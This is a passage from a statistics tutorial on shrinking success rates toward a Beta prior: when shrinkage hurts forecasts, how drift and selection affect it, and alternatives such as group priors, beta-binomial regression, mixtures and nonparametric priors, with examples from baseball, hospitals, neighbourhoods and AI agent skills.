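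| Fogliato and colleagues, multiple choice | From about 10 questions | Raw rate; regression | 30%; 20% |

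## When does shrinkage make forecasts worse?

Shrinkage beat the raw rates in most of these tests, but it can make forecasts less accurate for some units. If K is far too large, it can also make forecasts less accurate on average.

### Units far from the average

Consider one unit with true rate p and n trials, hold m and K fixed, and let w = n/(n + K) be the weight on the raw rate. Compared with the raw rate, shrinkage removes (1 − w²) × p(1 − p)/n of error due to luck and adds (1 − w)² × (p − m)² of error due to bias. It helps if it removes more than it adds. Dividing both amounts by (1 − w)², and using the fact that (1 + w)/(1 − w) equals 1 + 2n/K, gives the condition

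(p − m)² < p(1 − p) × (2/K + 1/n).

The condition is strictest when K is infinite, which makes the forecast equal to the prior mean, m. The unit's true rate, p, must then be within one standard deviation of the raw rate from m. If K equals n, the limit is about 1.7 standard deviations. A small enough K satisfies the condition for any true rate except 0 and 1, so a little shrinkage would improve the forecast even for a very unusual unit. But how small K must be depends on p, which the forecaster doesn't know.

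Clemente is close to the limit. If his average of 0.346 for the rest of the 1970 season was his true rate, he was 0.081 above the grand mean. With 45 at-bats and a K of 167, the limit is 0.088, so shrinkage would still be expected to improve his forecast. If his true average was above about 0.353, shrinkage would be expected to make the forecast worse. Luck affected his later average too much to tell which side of the limit he was on.

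In the running example, with m = 0.30, K = 40 and 10 trials, shrinkage lowers the expected error for units with true rates between 0.16 and 0.49, or about 98% of units. With 1,000 trials, the range narrows to 0.21–0.41, and shrinkage raises the expected error for the 16% or so of units outside it. The increase is small because the prior mean has a weight of only 0.04 in their forecasts.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *Bayesian-Agent* for m = 0.50 and K = 2. They estimate success rates for an AI agent's stored skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. After 10 attempts, shrinkage helps if a skill's true success rate is between 0.14 and 0.86, so it would tend to hurt forecasts for a skill that nearly always works. On 40 financial tasks, they compared a more elaborate Bayesian system with one that used raw rates. In one software setup, the Bayesian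 system solved 28 tasks with each of two language models, while the raw-rate system solved 15 and 18. In another, the Bayesian system solved 21 and 26, and the raw-rate system solved 21 and 23.

Forecasters can't check the condition by substituting the raw rate for p. For a unit with 6 successes in 10 trials, the posterior probability that the true rate is above 0.49, where shrinkage starts to make forecasts worse, is only about 3%. Substituting the raw rate would nevertheless rule out shrinkage, because that rate is 0.30 above the prior mean and the limit calculated from it is 0.19.

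Vassend and colleagues suggest leaving players known to be outstanding out of the shrinkage. This makes sense when the knowledge comes from other data, such as earlier seasons. Leaving out the players with the highest current averages would exempt the luckiest ones, who need the correction most. Position can also identify unusual players. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling of Hitting Performance in Baseball*, Jensen, McShane and Wyner forecast home runs for 2006. Their model's largest errors were for designated hitters, who bat but don't field, and it seemed to shrink those players' forecasts too much.

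### A prior that is too strong

Averaging over a population replaces p(1 − p) with E[p(1 − p)] and (p − m)² with V. Let K* be the best prior strength, E[p(1 − p)]/V. If every unit has n trials and the forecaster knows m, shrinkage with strength K has a lower average squared error than the raw rates when

1/K* < 2/K + 1/n.

If K is no more than twice K*, shrinkage helps for every n. If K is larger, shrinkage helps only when n is below K × K*/(K − 2K*). For the grand mean, where K is infinite, this limit equals K*, so the grand mean beats the raw rates exactly when n is below K*.

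The table applies this to the running example, where K* is 40. Each entry is the average squared error as a fraction of the raw rates' error.

| K used | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 40 (best) | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| Infinite (grand mean) | 0.25 | 2.50 | 25 |

With 100 trials, a K of 200 raises the average squared error from 0.0020 to 0.0025. At that K, shrinkage does worse than the raw rates above about 67 trials. A K that is too small gives up some of the possible improvement but never does worse than the raw rates, so a forecaster who mainly wants to avoid making forecasts worse should prefer a low K.

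An error of d in m also raises the average squared distance between the true rates and the prior mean from V to V + d². With the best K, shrinkage beats the raw rates on average as long as d is smaller than the standard deviation of the raw rates. In the running example, that limit is 0.16 with 10 trials and 0.085 with 100. A rough prior mean is therefore good enough for very short records, but longer records need a more accurate one.

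### When true rates change

Forecasts also get worse when the units themselves change between the record and the period the forecast covers. Suppose the mean and spread of the true rates stay the same, but each unit's future true rate has a correlation of only r with its past one. The best weight on the raw rate is the covariance between the raw rate and the future true rate, divided by the variance of the raw rate:

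rV/(V + E[p(1 − p)]/n) = r × n/(n + K*).

As records get longer, this weight approaches r, while the usual weight n/(n + K) approaches 1. For the two to match, K would have to equal K*/r + n(1 − r)/r, which grows with n, so no single K gives the best weight for both short and long records. The table shows this for the running example with r = 0.8.

| Trials (n) | Best weight | K that gives it | Error of raw rate | Error with K = 40 | Error with best weight |
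|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 53 | 0.0225 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 75 | 0.0041 | 0.0029 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 300 | 0.0023 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

Drift in true rates barely affects the choice of weight for short records because luck is still the main source of error. For units with 1,000 trials, drift makes the raw rate's error about eleven times as large as it would be otherwise.

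Drift is a reason to shrink more, so it never makes the raw rate better than a shrunken rate with K = K*. But if r is below 0.5, forecasts with K = K* are worse than the grand mean at every record length. With r = 0.3 and 1,000 trials, their average squared error is 0.0071, compared with 0.0051 for the grand mean. A change that moves all the true rates by the same amount adds the same error to all three forecasts, so it doesn't change which is most accurate.

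Brown found little sign that hitters' ability drifts between the two halves of a baseball season, but it drifts more between seasons. FanGraphs' *Estimating True Talent in Past Years* uses a regression to estimate hitters' ability in a given season from that season and the ones on either side. It uses weighted on-base average, which gives more credit for more valuable outcomes. The season before got 0.45 times the weight of the season being estimated, and the season after got 0.60 times. The three seasons had similar amounts of playing time, so their weights should have been similar if ability never changed.

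In *The 2004 Marcels* (2004), TangoTiger describes Marcel, a deliberately simple baseball forecasting system that gives recent seasons more weight. It is meant as the least one should expect from any forecaster. For hitters, it multiplies the last three seasons' totals by 5, 4 and 3, starting with the most recent, then adds 1,200 plate appearances (turns at bat, including walks) at the league-average rate. For pitchers, the weights are 3, 2 and 1.

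Carlos Beltran's weighted totals for 2001 to 2003 were 318 home runs in 7,938 plate appearances. Marcel adds 1,200 league-average plate appearances, with 34.4 home runs, which lowers his rate from 0.0401 to 0.0386. Because the latest season counts five times, the 1,200 added plate appearances carry as much weight as 240 actual ones from that season. A hitter with 600 plate appearances every year gets a weight of 0.86 on his own record, however long his career, because Marcel uses only the last three seasons. The weight therefore has a ceiling below 1, as the formula for drift requires.

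Marcel is hard to beat by much. For 118 leading home-run hitters in 2006, Jensen and colleagues report a median error of 4.41 home runs for Marcel, 4.40 for their own model and 4.68 for PECOTA, a commercial system. Marcel had the largest root mean squared error, at 7.82, against 7.33 for their model and 7.11 for PECOTA. The comparison doesn't show how much of Marcel's accuracy comes from discounting old seasons. FanGraphs' *Yet Another Projection System* describes a newer system that also gives recent seasons more weight and moves noisier statistics further toward the mean.

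### Picking the best units

Regression to the mean matters most when forecasters use success rates to choose units. *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures* warns of serious bias when an analyst selects the populations with the largest sample means and uses those means as estimates. In the running example, the best raw rate among 100 units with 10 trials each averages 0.73, but the true rate of the unit that achieved it averages 0.39. The shrunken rate for that unit also averages 0.39, so using it as the forecast corrects the bias.

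Shrinkage works for units selected for their high success rates only if the prior describes the top of the population well. If a few units have true success rates much higher than the prior predicts, they will often be among those selected, and their shrunken rates will be too low.

Shrinkage doesn't change which units the forecaster picks when all records have the same length. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) proves a broader version of this for normal data. If all measurements are equally precise, ranking by the posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the probability of being among the best.

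Gu and Koenker find that when the variance due to luck equals the variance of the true values, about 53% of the units that the best ranking places in the top tenth don't belong there, even if the forecaster knows the distribution of true values exactly. For success rates, the two variances are equal when each record has K* trials. With five times as many trials, about 30% of the selections would still be wrong.

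Shrinkage can change the ranking of units with different numbers of trials, as it did for the cities in El Salvador. With m = 0.30 and K = 40, a unit with 6 successes in 10 trials has a shrunken rate of 0.360, and one with 40 in 100 has 0.371, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw rate. If the prior is right for both units, this is the right order for choosing a group with the highest average true rate.

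Ranking by shrunken rates may not suit a talent scout looking for exceptional units. Only about 2.4% of units in this population have true rates above 0.45. The unit with 10 trials has about a 10% chance of being one of them, compared with only about 3% for the unit with 100 trials. The unit with the longer record is more likely to have a good true rate but less likely to have a very high one. A scout who uses this ranking will miss many units with short records that deserve another look.

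Gu and Koenker show how much the ranking rule can matter in a population where 5% of units are far better than the rest. They compare two rules that allow the same proportion of wrong selections. Ranking by the probability that a unit's true value is above zero identifies 39% of the best units, compared with 69% when ranking by the probability that the unit belongs in the top 5%.

Shrinkage can also lead to worse selections than raw rates. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studies 15 measures of adult outcomes for children from low-income families in different US neighbourhoods. For some measures, neighbourhoods with fewer such children have noisier estimates but better outcomes, so ordinary shrinkage pulls their estimates toward a mean that is too low. Chen used each method to select the top third of neighbourhoods in each of 20 large urban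 areas, then scored the selections with a version of data thinning for normally distributed data. For 3 of the 15 measures, the neighbourhoods selected using ordinary shrinkage had worse outcomes on average than those selected using raw estimates.

Shrinkage can also make the forecasts themselves less accurate. In simulations modelled on the same data, Chen found that ordinary shrinkage, which used no other information about the neighbourhoods, had a higher squared error than the raw estimates for at least five measures. The problem was mild for the measure that a housing programme in Seattle had used to recommend neighbourhoods, and choosing neighbourhoods by the shrunken estimates still gave better selections than choosing by the raw ones.

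### Counting units above a threshold

Shrunken rates understate how much units differ, so they are a poor guide to how many units are very good or very bad. In the running example with 10 trials, the true rate is above 0.40 for about 9% of units, the raw rate for about 17%, and the shrunken rate for only about 0.06%. A regulator who counted shrunken rates would conclude that hardly any units have a true rate that high.

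Differences in record length make these counts harder to interpret. If half the units had 10 trials and half had 1,000, more than 99% of those with shrunken rates above 0.40 would have 1,000 trials, even though both halves had the same distribution of true rates. With raw rates, the units with 10 trials would be overrepresented instead.

To count units above a threshold, the forecaster should add up all the units' posterior probabilities of being above it. If the prior is right, this gives 9% on average in the example. For reports that need one number per unit, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, suggest "triple-goal" estimates, which are made by estimating the distribution of true values and assigning values from it to the units in order of rank. These estimates have a realistic spread and are only slightly less accurate for individual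 units than posterior means.

### Is shrinkage fair to small units?

Staff at a small hospital may also feel that they are being judged by other hospitals' work, because their shrunken rate depends mostly on other hospitals' patients. Suppose a "success" in the running example is a surgical complication. A hospital with no complications among 10 patients gets a forecast of 0.24, the lowest possible for that number of patients. If two hospitals both have a true rate of 0.15, the forecast averages 0.27 for the one with 10 patients and 0.19 for the one with 100, so the small hospital gets less credit for equally good care. Shrinkage also hides poor care at other small hospitals.

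Ash and colleagues wrote their paper for the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, after stakeholders complained that its method masked the performance of small hospitals. They reply that the aim is to get closer to each hospital's true performance, and a small hospital's raw figures are weak evidence of it. In the example, if the hospitals come from the population that the prior describes, those with 10 patients and no complications have true rates that average 0.24. A published rate of 0 would be too low for nearly all of them. Raw rates would also make some average hospitals look dangerous because of a few unlucky cases.

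Shrinkage can make forecasts worse when groups with little data differ systematically from the average they are shrunk toward. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015), Ash and colleagues examine Medicare's model for deaths after heart attacks. Some small hospitals treat only a few heart attacks a year, so the model predicts that each of them is close to the national average, and they have too little data to show otherwise. Ash and colleagues ask, "Is this a discovery or an assumption?" Research has fairly consistently found higher death rates at hospitals with few patients, so discovering that these hospitals are close to average would be surprising. They call it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics instead of one national average.

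The choice also depends on which mistakes do more harm. OR Manager (2016), a trade publication for managers of operating rooms, reports a comparison of models with and without shrinkage for hospitals with few cases. The model with shrinkage missed 90.6% of low-quality hospitals, while the one without it missed 65.3%. But only 5.3% of the hospitals that the shrinkage model labelled low-quality were actually average, compared with 38.9% for the other model. The researchers favour shrinkage if wrongly penalising an average hospital is worse than missing a bad one. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors might reasonably prefer the model without shrinkage, since an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than an undetected danger.

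The regulator could catch more bad hospitals without returning to raw rates. It could inspect every hospital whose posterior probability of being dangerous exceeds, say, 10%, even if its shrunken rate looks ordinary. Ash and colleagues recommend publishing such probabilities, which make it clear that a small hospital's average forecast may reflect a lack of data rather than average care.

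## What should replace a single Beta prior when the units are not alike?

Shrinking every unit toward one mean assumes that the units are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any results, the forecaster has no reason to expect one unit's true rate to be higher than another's. Exchangeable units can still have very different true rates. For example, a forecaster can treat unlabelled records from good and bad hospitals as exchangeable, but not after learning which hospitals are good. Differences in the number of trials also make units non-exchangeable if better units get more trials, as in baseball.

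Suppose half the units belong to group A, where true rates average 0.20, and half to group B, where they average 0.40. Within each group the true rates follow a Beta distribution with K = 100. Over the whole population, the mean is 0.30 and the spread V is 0.0120, of which 0.0100 comes from the difference between the groups. A single prior for all the units therefore has a K of only about 16.5. The table compares forecasts from 10 trials per unit, assuming the forecaster knows every m and K.

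| Forecast | After 3 successes in 10 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.30 | 0.0198 |
| Grand mean | 0.30 | 0.0120 |
| Single prior | 0.30 | 0.0075 |
| Mean of the unit's group | 0.20 or 0.40 | 0.0020 |
| Separate prior for each group | 0.21 or 0.39 | 0.0018 |

Forecasts from the single prior are more accurate than the raw rates, but they are on average 0.06 too high in group A and 0.06 too low in group B. A unit with 3 successes gets a forecast of 0.30, though hardly any unit has a true rate near that.

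Unequal numbers of trials can make this much worse. If each unit in group A has 10 trials and each unit in group B has 1,000, total successes divided by total trials is 0.398. Shrinking group A's rates toward that figure, with K still at 16.5, raises their average squared error from 0.0158 to 0.0181.

### A separate mean for each group

The simplest remedy is to give each known group its own prior mean, which worked well for pitchers and non-pitchers in Brown's data. The cost is that each mean has to be estimated from fewer units. Morris's corrected variance, described earlier, includes a term for this. If all records have the same length, estimating c means instead of knowing them raises the average squared error by a fraction

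c × K/(total trials),

where K is the prior strength within groups. With two groups, K = 100 and 10 trials per unit, 200 units keep the increase to 10%.

A group should have its own mean if its true mean differs from the overall mean by more than the standard error of the group's average. In the running example, with m = 0.30, K = 40 and 10 trials per unit, that standard error is 0.051 for a group of 10 units and 0.016 for a group of 100. If the groups are so small that each contains one unit, each group mean is that unit's raw rate and nothing shrinks. Small groups should share one K, because estimating a spread takes far more units than estimating a mean.

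### Beta-binomial regression

Groups don't work well for a characteristic such as age, which varies continuously. *Beta-binomial regression* instead gives each unit a prior mean μ that depends on its characteristics x₁ to x_k:

log[μ/(1 − μ)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k.

The forecast is then (y + Kμ)/(n + K). The forecaster estimates K and the coefficients together by maximising the beta-binomial likelihood, with μ in place of m.

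Variance Explained's *Understanding beta binomial regression (using baseball statistics)* applies this to the batting careers from its earlier tutorial. Players with 5 to 20 career at-bats have a median average of 0.167, so a prior centred on about 0.26 overrates them. The new model uses the natural logarithm of at-bats as its only predictor. For simplicity it models μ directly instead of its log odds, and the fitted line is

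μ = 0.1426 + 0.0153 × log(at-bats).

The prior mean is 0.178 for a player with 10 at-bats, 0.248 for one with 1,000 and 0.284 for one with 10,000. K rises from about 300 to 541 because at-bats now explain some of the spread. The forecast for a player with 4 hits in 10 at-bats falls from 0.264 under the single prior to 0.182. For a player with 300 hits in 1,000 at-bats, it falls only from 0.291 to 0.282.

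These describe finished careers well, but a forecaster shouldn't apply them to a rookie. A player whose whole career lasted 10 at-bats was probably weak, whereas a rookie with 10 at-bats so far may go on to have 5,000. The regression has to use records as they stood on the date of the forecast.

The number of trials can also depend on luck. If every player has a true average of 0.25, and managers drop anyone with fewer than 2 hits in the first 10 at-bats, the dropped players will have an observed average of about 0.077. A flexible regression on at-bats would estimate their true average as 0.077, and so count their bad luck twice. A predictor fixed before the first trial, such as last season's at-bats, avoids this problem.

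Estimating each coefficient adds about as much error as estimating one group mean. In the running example, having 40 units per coefficient keeps the added error to about 10%. A forecaster who tries fifty predictors and keeps the best three has to count all fifty, because some will fit the noise in the records by chance.

### Shrinking toward a model's forecast

A machine-learning model can replace the regression when there are many possible predictors. Let f be the model's forecast for a unit and A the average squared distance between the true rates and these forecasts. A takes over the role of V, so

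K = E[p(1 − p)]/A, and the shrunken rate is (y + Kf)/(n + K).

The poorer the model, the larger A is, and the more weight the forecasts give to the raw rates rather than to f. Fay and Herriot used this idea in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from census data.

A model that explains half the spread in the running example mostly benefits units with short records. It cuts the average squared error by 44% with 10 trials per unit, by 22% with 100 and by 4% with 1,000.

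Fogliato and colleagues estimate A by the method of moments, measuring each raw rate's distance from its forecast instead of from m. This fails badly if the model was fitted to those same raw rates. Suppose an overfitted model in the running example returns the midpoint between each unit's raw rate and 0.30. Its forecasts are so close to the raw rates that the estimate of A is zero, so the formula uses the forecasts unchanged. The raw rates then get a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.20, which raises the error by 56%.

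*Cross-fitting* prevents this. Fogliato and colleagues split the data into two halves, fit the model on one and forecast the other, then swap. Chen and Lei use ten parts, and their fitted weight on the model was 0.24 for the callback gaps and 0.01 for the colleges. Cross-fitting corrects the estimate of A, but it can't make a model accurate if there are too few units to train it.

### Mixtures of Beta distributions

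Sometimes the forecaster suspects that there are groups but doesn't know which group each unit belongs to. A *mixture* prior assumes that a fraction of the units come from one Beta distribution and the rest from another. Variance Explained's *Understanding mixture models and expectation-maximization (using baseball statistics)* fits a mixture prior to 3,209 National League players with at least 20 at-bats, including pitchers, without using their positions.

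The algorithm starts by assigning players to two clusters at random. It fits a Beta prior to each cluster, moves each player to the cluster whose prior makes the player's record more probable, and repeats both steps. The assignments settled after about three rounds.

| Prior | Share of players | Mean | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Beta | 100% | 0.220 | 58 |
| Lower cluster | 23% | 0.121 | 355 |
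| Upper cluster | 77% | 0.252 | 390 |

The single prior must have a small K to cover both clusters, so it shrinks too little and toward a mean that fits neither cluster. Among players it assigned with at least 80% confidence, the mixture put 23 of 2,049 non-pitchers and 157 of 650 pitchers in the wrong cluster.

A unit's forecast is the average of its two shrunken rates, weighted by the posterior probability of each cluster. Mike Mahoney had 18 hits in 100 at-bats. His shrunken rate is 0.134 in the lower cluster and 0.237 in the upper one, and the probability that he belongs to the lower one is about 23%. His forecast is therefore 0.213, compared with 0.195 under the single prior. Mahoney was not a pitcher, and a forecaster who knew that would have used 0.237. For Juan Nicasio, a pitcher with 12 hits in 100 at-bats, the mixture lowers the forecast from 0.157 to about 0.13.

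Assigning each player entirely to the more likely cluster is a shortcut that removes the overlap between clusters and tends to make each look tighter than it is. The standard version of the algorithm splits each player between clusters according to the player's probability of belonging to each.

Fitting a mixture requires enough trials per unit as well as many units. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) considers the simplest case, where each of two groups has a single true rate. The three unknowns are the two rates and the share of units in one group. With two trials per unit, there are only three possible success counts, and their probabilities must sum to one, so the data can determine only two numbers. Adding more units cannot fix this, so at least three trials per unit are needed. A mixture of two Betas has five unknowns and by the same count needs at least five trials per unit.

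An overfitted model usually has an extra cluster for a few lucky units. Adding a cluster never lowers the maximized likelihood, so the likelihood alone can't determine how many clusters to use.

### Estimating the whole distribution

The most flexible option is to assume no shape for the prior. In *nonparametric maximum likelihood*, the forecaster lays a fine grid of possible true rates between 0 and 1 and finds the share of units at each grid point that makes the observed counts most probable. Bayes' rule then gives each unit's forecast, as it did for the toy population with two true rates. According to *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024), the idea of estimating the prior this way goes back to a 1950 abstract by Robbins, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz developed it in 1956. It only became practical in 1978, when Laird showed how to compute the estimate.

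With success counts, this method has a limit that more units can't remove. The probability of y successes in n trials is a constant times the average of p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y) over the population, where p is a unit's true success rate. Multiplied out, this contains no power of p above pⁿ. We can therefore learn only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ from the counts. These averages are the first n *moments* of the distribution of true rates.

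Two populations can produce the same data but have different best forecasts. Suppose half the units in one population have a true rate p of 0.20 and half have 0.40, while in the other 80% have 0.25 and 20% have 0.50. In both, p averages 0.30 and p² averages 0.10, so with two trials per unit, 50% of units are expected to have no successes, 40% one and 10% two. The best forecast after two successes is 0.360 in the first population and 0.375 in the second. Other populations that fit the same data give forecasts from 0.33 to 0.43. A Beta prior fitted to these data gives 0.364 because it assumes a particular shape for the distribution of true rates.

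A third trial distinguishes the two populations in principle, but it would take roughly 18,000 units to see the difference at two standard errors.

The best forecast after n trials depends on moment n + 1 of the distribution of true rates, but n trials per unit determine only the first n moments. These are enough to determine the best forecast after n − 1 trials. For a unit with x successes in n − 1 trials, it is the fraction of such units that succeed on the remaining trial. Chen and Lei recount that Griffin and Krutchkoff derived a forecast from the observed frequencies alone in 1971. Such forecasts are noisy. With 1,000 units of 10 trials in the running example, the forecast for a unit with 6 successes in 9 trials has a standard error of about 0.07, almost as large as the standard deviation of the true rates. Nonparametric maximum likelihood reduces the noise by requiring all the forecasts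 to come from a single distribution of true rates.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, points out that the fitted distribution is only one of many that match the data. In Ye's application, the units are test problems and the trials are a language model's attempts at them. A moderate number of attempts closely bounds the share of problems that the model solves at least half the time. The data give only a useful lower limit on the share it could ever solve, because a problem with no successes may still have a small positive success rate. Ye therefore reports ranges for such quantities instead of single estimates.

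More trials per unit can also reveal features that a single Beta would miss. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) shows which moments of the distribution of employers' callback rates can be recovered from a given number of fictitious applications per job. In experiments with enough applications to recover the third moment, it finds that most firms barely discriminate and a few discriminate heavily.

A free-form prior is worth trying when there are many hundreds of units with at least moderately long records. With fewer units, it tends to concentrate on a handful of rates and pull the forecasts toward them, even if the true rates vary smoothly.

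### When precision predicts the rate

A free-form prior doesn't help if it is the same for long and short records. Chen tackles this for estimates with normal errors and known standard errors σ. In Chen's model, the true values of units with standard error σ have mean m(σ) and standard deviation s(σ). Both can vary with σ in any smooth way, but the shape of the distribution stays the same. The method has three steps:

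1. Fit a smooth curve of the estimates against σ, which gives m(σ). Fit another to the squared distances from that curve and subtract σ², which gives s²(σ).
2. Subtract m(σ) from each estimate and divide by s(σ), so that precision no longer predicts the true value. Estimate the common shape by nonparametric maximum likelihood.
3. Compute each unit's posterior mean under that shape and convert it back to the original scale.

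A simpler version assumes the prior has a normal shape. It gives the unit's own estimate a weight of s²(σ)/(s²(σ) + σ²) and gives the remaining weight to m(σ).

Chen tested both versions in simulations modelled on the 15 measures of neighbourhood outcomes. The table shows how much of the possible reduction in squared error each method achieved, where 100% is the reduction that a forecaster who knew the true distribution would achieve. The figures are medians over the 15 measures.

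| Prior | Without other facts about neighbourhoods | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, same for all | 30% | 70% |
| Free-form, same for all | 51% | 80% |
| Normal, depends on precision | 86% | 93% |
| Free-form, depends on precision | 87% | 95% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from letting the mean and spread depend on precision, and the free-form shape adds only a point or two. Using other facts about the neighbourhoods helps the ordinary methods a lot, partly because those facts are related to precision. For selecting neighbourhoods, Chen found that the new method improved on ordinary shrinkage by a median of 2.6 times as much as ordinary shrinkage improved on raw estimates.

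Success rates need an adjustment, because the standard error calculated from a raw rate depends on the rate itself. A unit with no successes gets a standard error of zero, so σ would partly encode the unit's luck. It is safer to let m and K depend on the number of trials:

shrunken rate = (y + K(n) × m(n))/(n + K(n)).

Among units with the same n, this is the best linear forecast whatever the shape of the prior. A forecaster can estimate m(n) and K(n) by beta-binomial regression, or by sorting units into a few bands by n and fitting each band separately.

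Chen and Lei used standard errors calculated from the raw rates, which may be why the free-form version did so badly on their college data. They couldn't apply either version to the job data because, with three applications per group, the standard errors take too few distinct values to fit a curve. Even with suitable data, fitting the curves requires a few hundred units spread over the range of record lengths, because with few units a flexible curve fits chance variation in their results.

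### Limiting how far a unit can move

The remedies so far require some information about how the units differ. Efron and Morris's *limited translation* rule is for exceptional units that the forecaster can't identify in advance. It uses the James–Stein estimate but caps how far each unit can move from its raw rate at a fixed number of that rate's standard deviations.

The cap depends on how much of the average improvement over the raw rates the forecaster wants to keep. For the 18 batters of 1970, Efron and Morris calculate that keeping 80% requires a cap of 0.68 standard deviations. This cap reduces the largest possible expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the sampling variance.

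| Player | Raw rate | James–Stein | Keeping 90% | Keeping 80% | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.334 | 0.351 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.313 | 0.329 | 0.298 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.233 | 0.218 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.200 |

Over all 18 players, the raw rates' total squared error was 3.5 times that of James–Stein, 3.9 times that of the 90% rule and 3.0 times that of the 80% rule. These differences come from very few players, so they are weak evidence about which cap is best.

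Keeping only 80% of the improvement from shrinkage can make forecasts much less accurate when records are short. In the running example with 10 trials, shrinkage lowers the average squared error from 0.0205 to 0.0041. Giving up a fifth of that reduction raises the error to 0.0074, which is worse than the 0.0051 from forecasting the grand mean for every unit. The rule fails because it leaves too much luck in the extreme rates. A unit with 6 successes in 10 trials would get a forecast of about 0.49 instead of 0.36, although its true rate has only about a 3% chance of being as high as 0.49. The rule has no extra quantities to estimate, so it needs no more units than James–Stein does.

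Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, get a similar effect by replacing the normal prior with one that has heavier tails, which makes exceptional units more probable. With a double exponential prior, the distance a unit can move levels off, much as under Efron and Morris's cap. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, a unit far enough from the average hardly moves. For the 18 batters, the heavy-tailed priors reduced the prediction error by up to 7%, which is too little to mean much with so few players.

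*Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) adds similar protection to a free-form prior by allowing for a 10% chance that the estimated prior is wrong. One of its rules is almost linear in the centre and shrinks much less in the tails.

### Choosing by held-out error

A forecaster doesn't have to decide in advance which of these assumptions is right, because held-out results can settle it:

1. Hold out a later period, or part of each unit's trials.
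2. Fit every candidate on the remaining data alone, starting with the grand mean and the single Beta prior. Repeat every choice there too, including the groups, the predictors and the number of clusters.
3. Score the candidates on the held-out results, with a standard error for each difference between them.
4. Choose the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best.

Before trying the complicated candidates, it helps to compare the single prior's average forecast with the average held-out rate, separately for each known group and for short and long records. In the example with groups A and B, the average forecasts would be off by 0.06 in opposite directions, a clear reason to give each group its own prior mean. If all the averages match, there is much less reason to add groups or predictors.

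Testing on a later period is better than thinning when results affect the number of trials. In the example of the dropped players, thinning would split each unlucky record into two unlucky parts, so the faulty regression would seem to forecast well. Only new at-bats would show that these players' true average was 0.25. Chen also warns against comparing methods on data simulated from a prior that one of them estimated, since this is likely to favour that method.

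The number of units needed to compare candidates depends on how much they differ. With 10 trials for fitting and 10 held out, about 65 units are enough to show at two standard errors that separate priors beat the single prior for groups A and B. In the toy population with true rates of 0.20 and 0.40, detecting the 2% advantage of the exact posterior mean over the linear formula would take roughly 3,000 units. A forecaster with fewer units would lose very little by keeping the linear formula.
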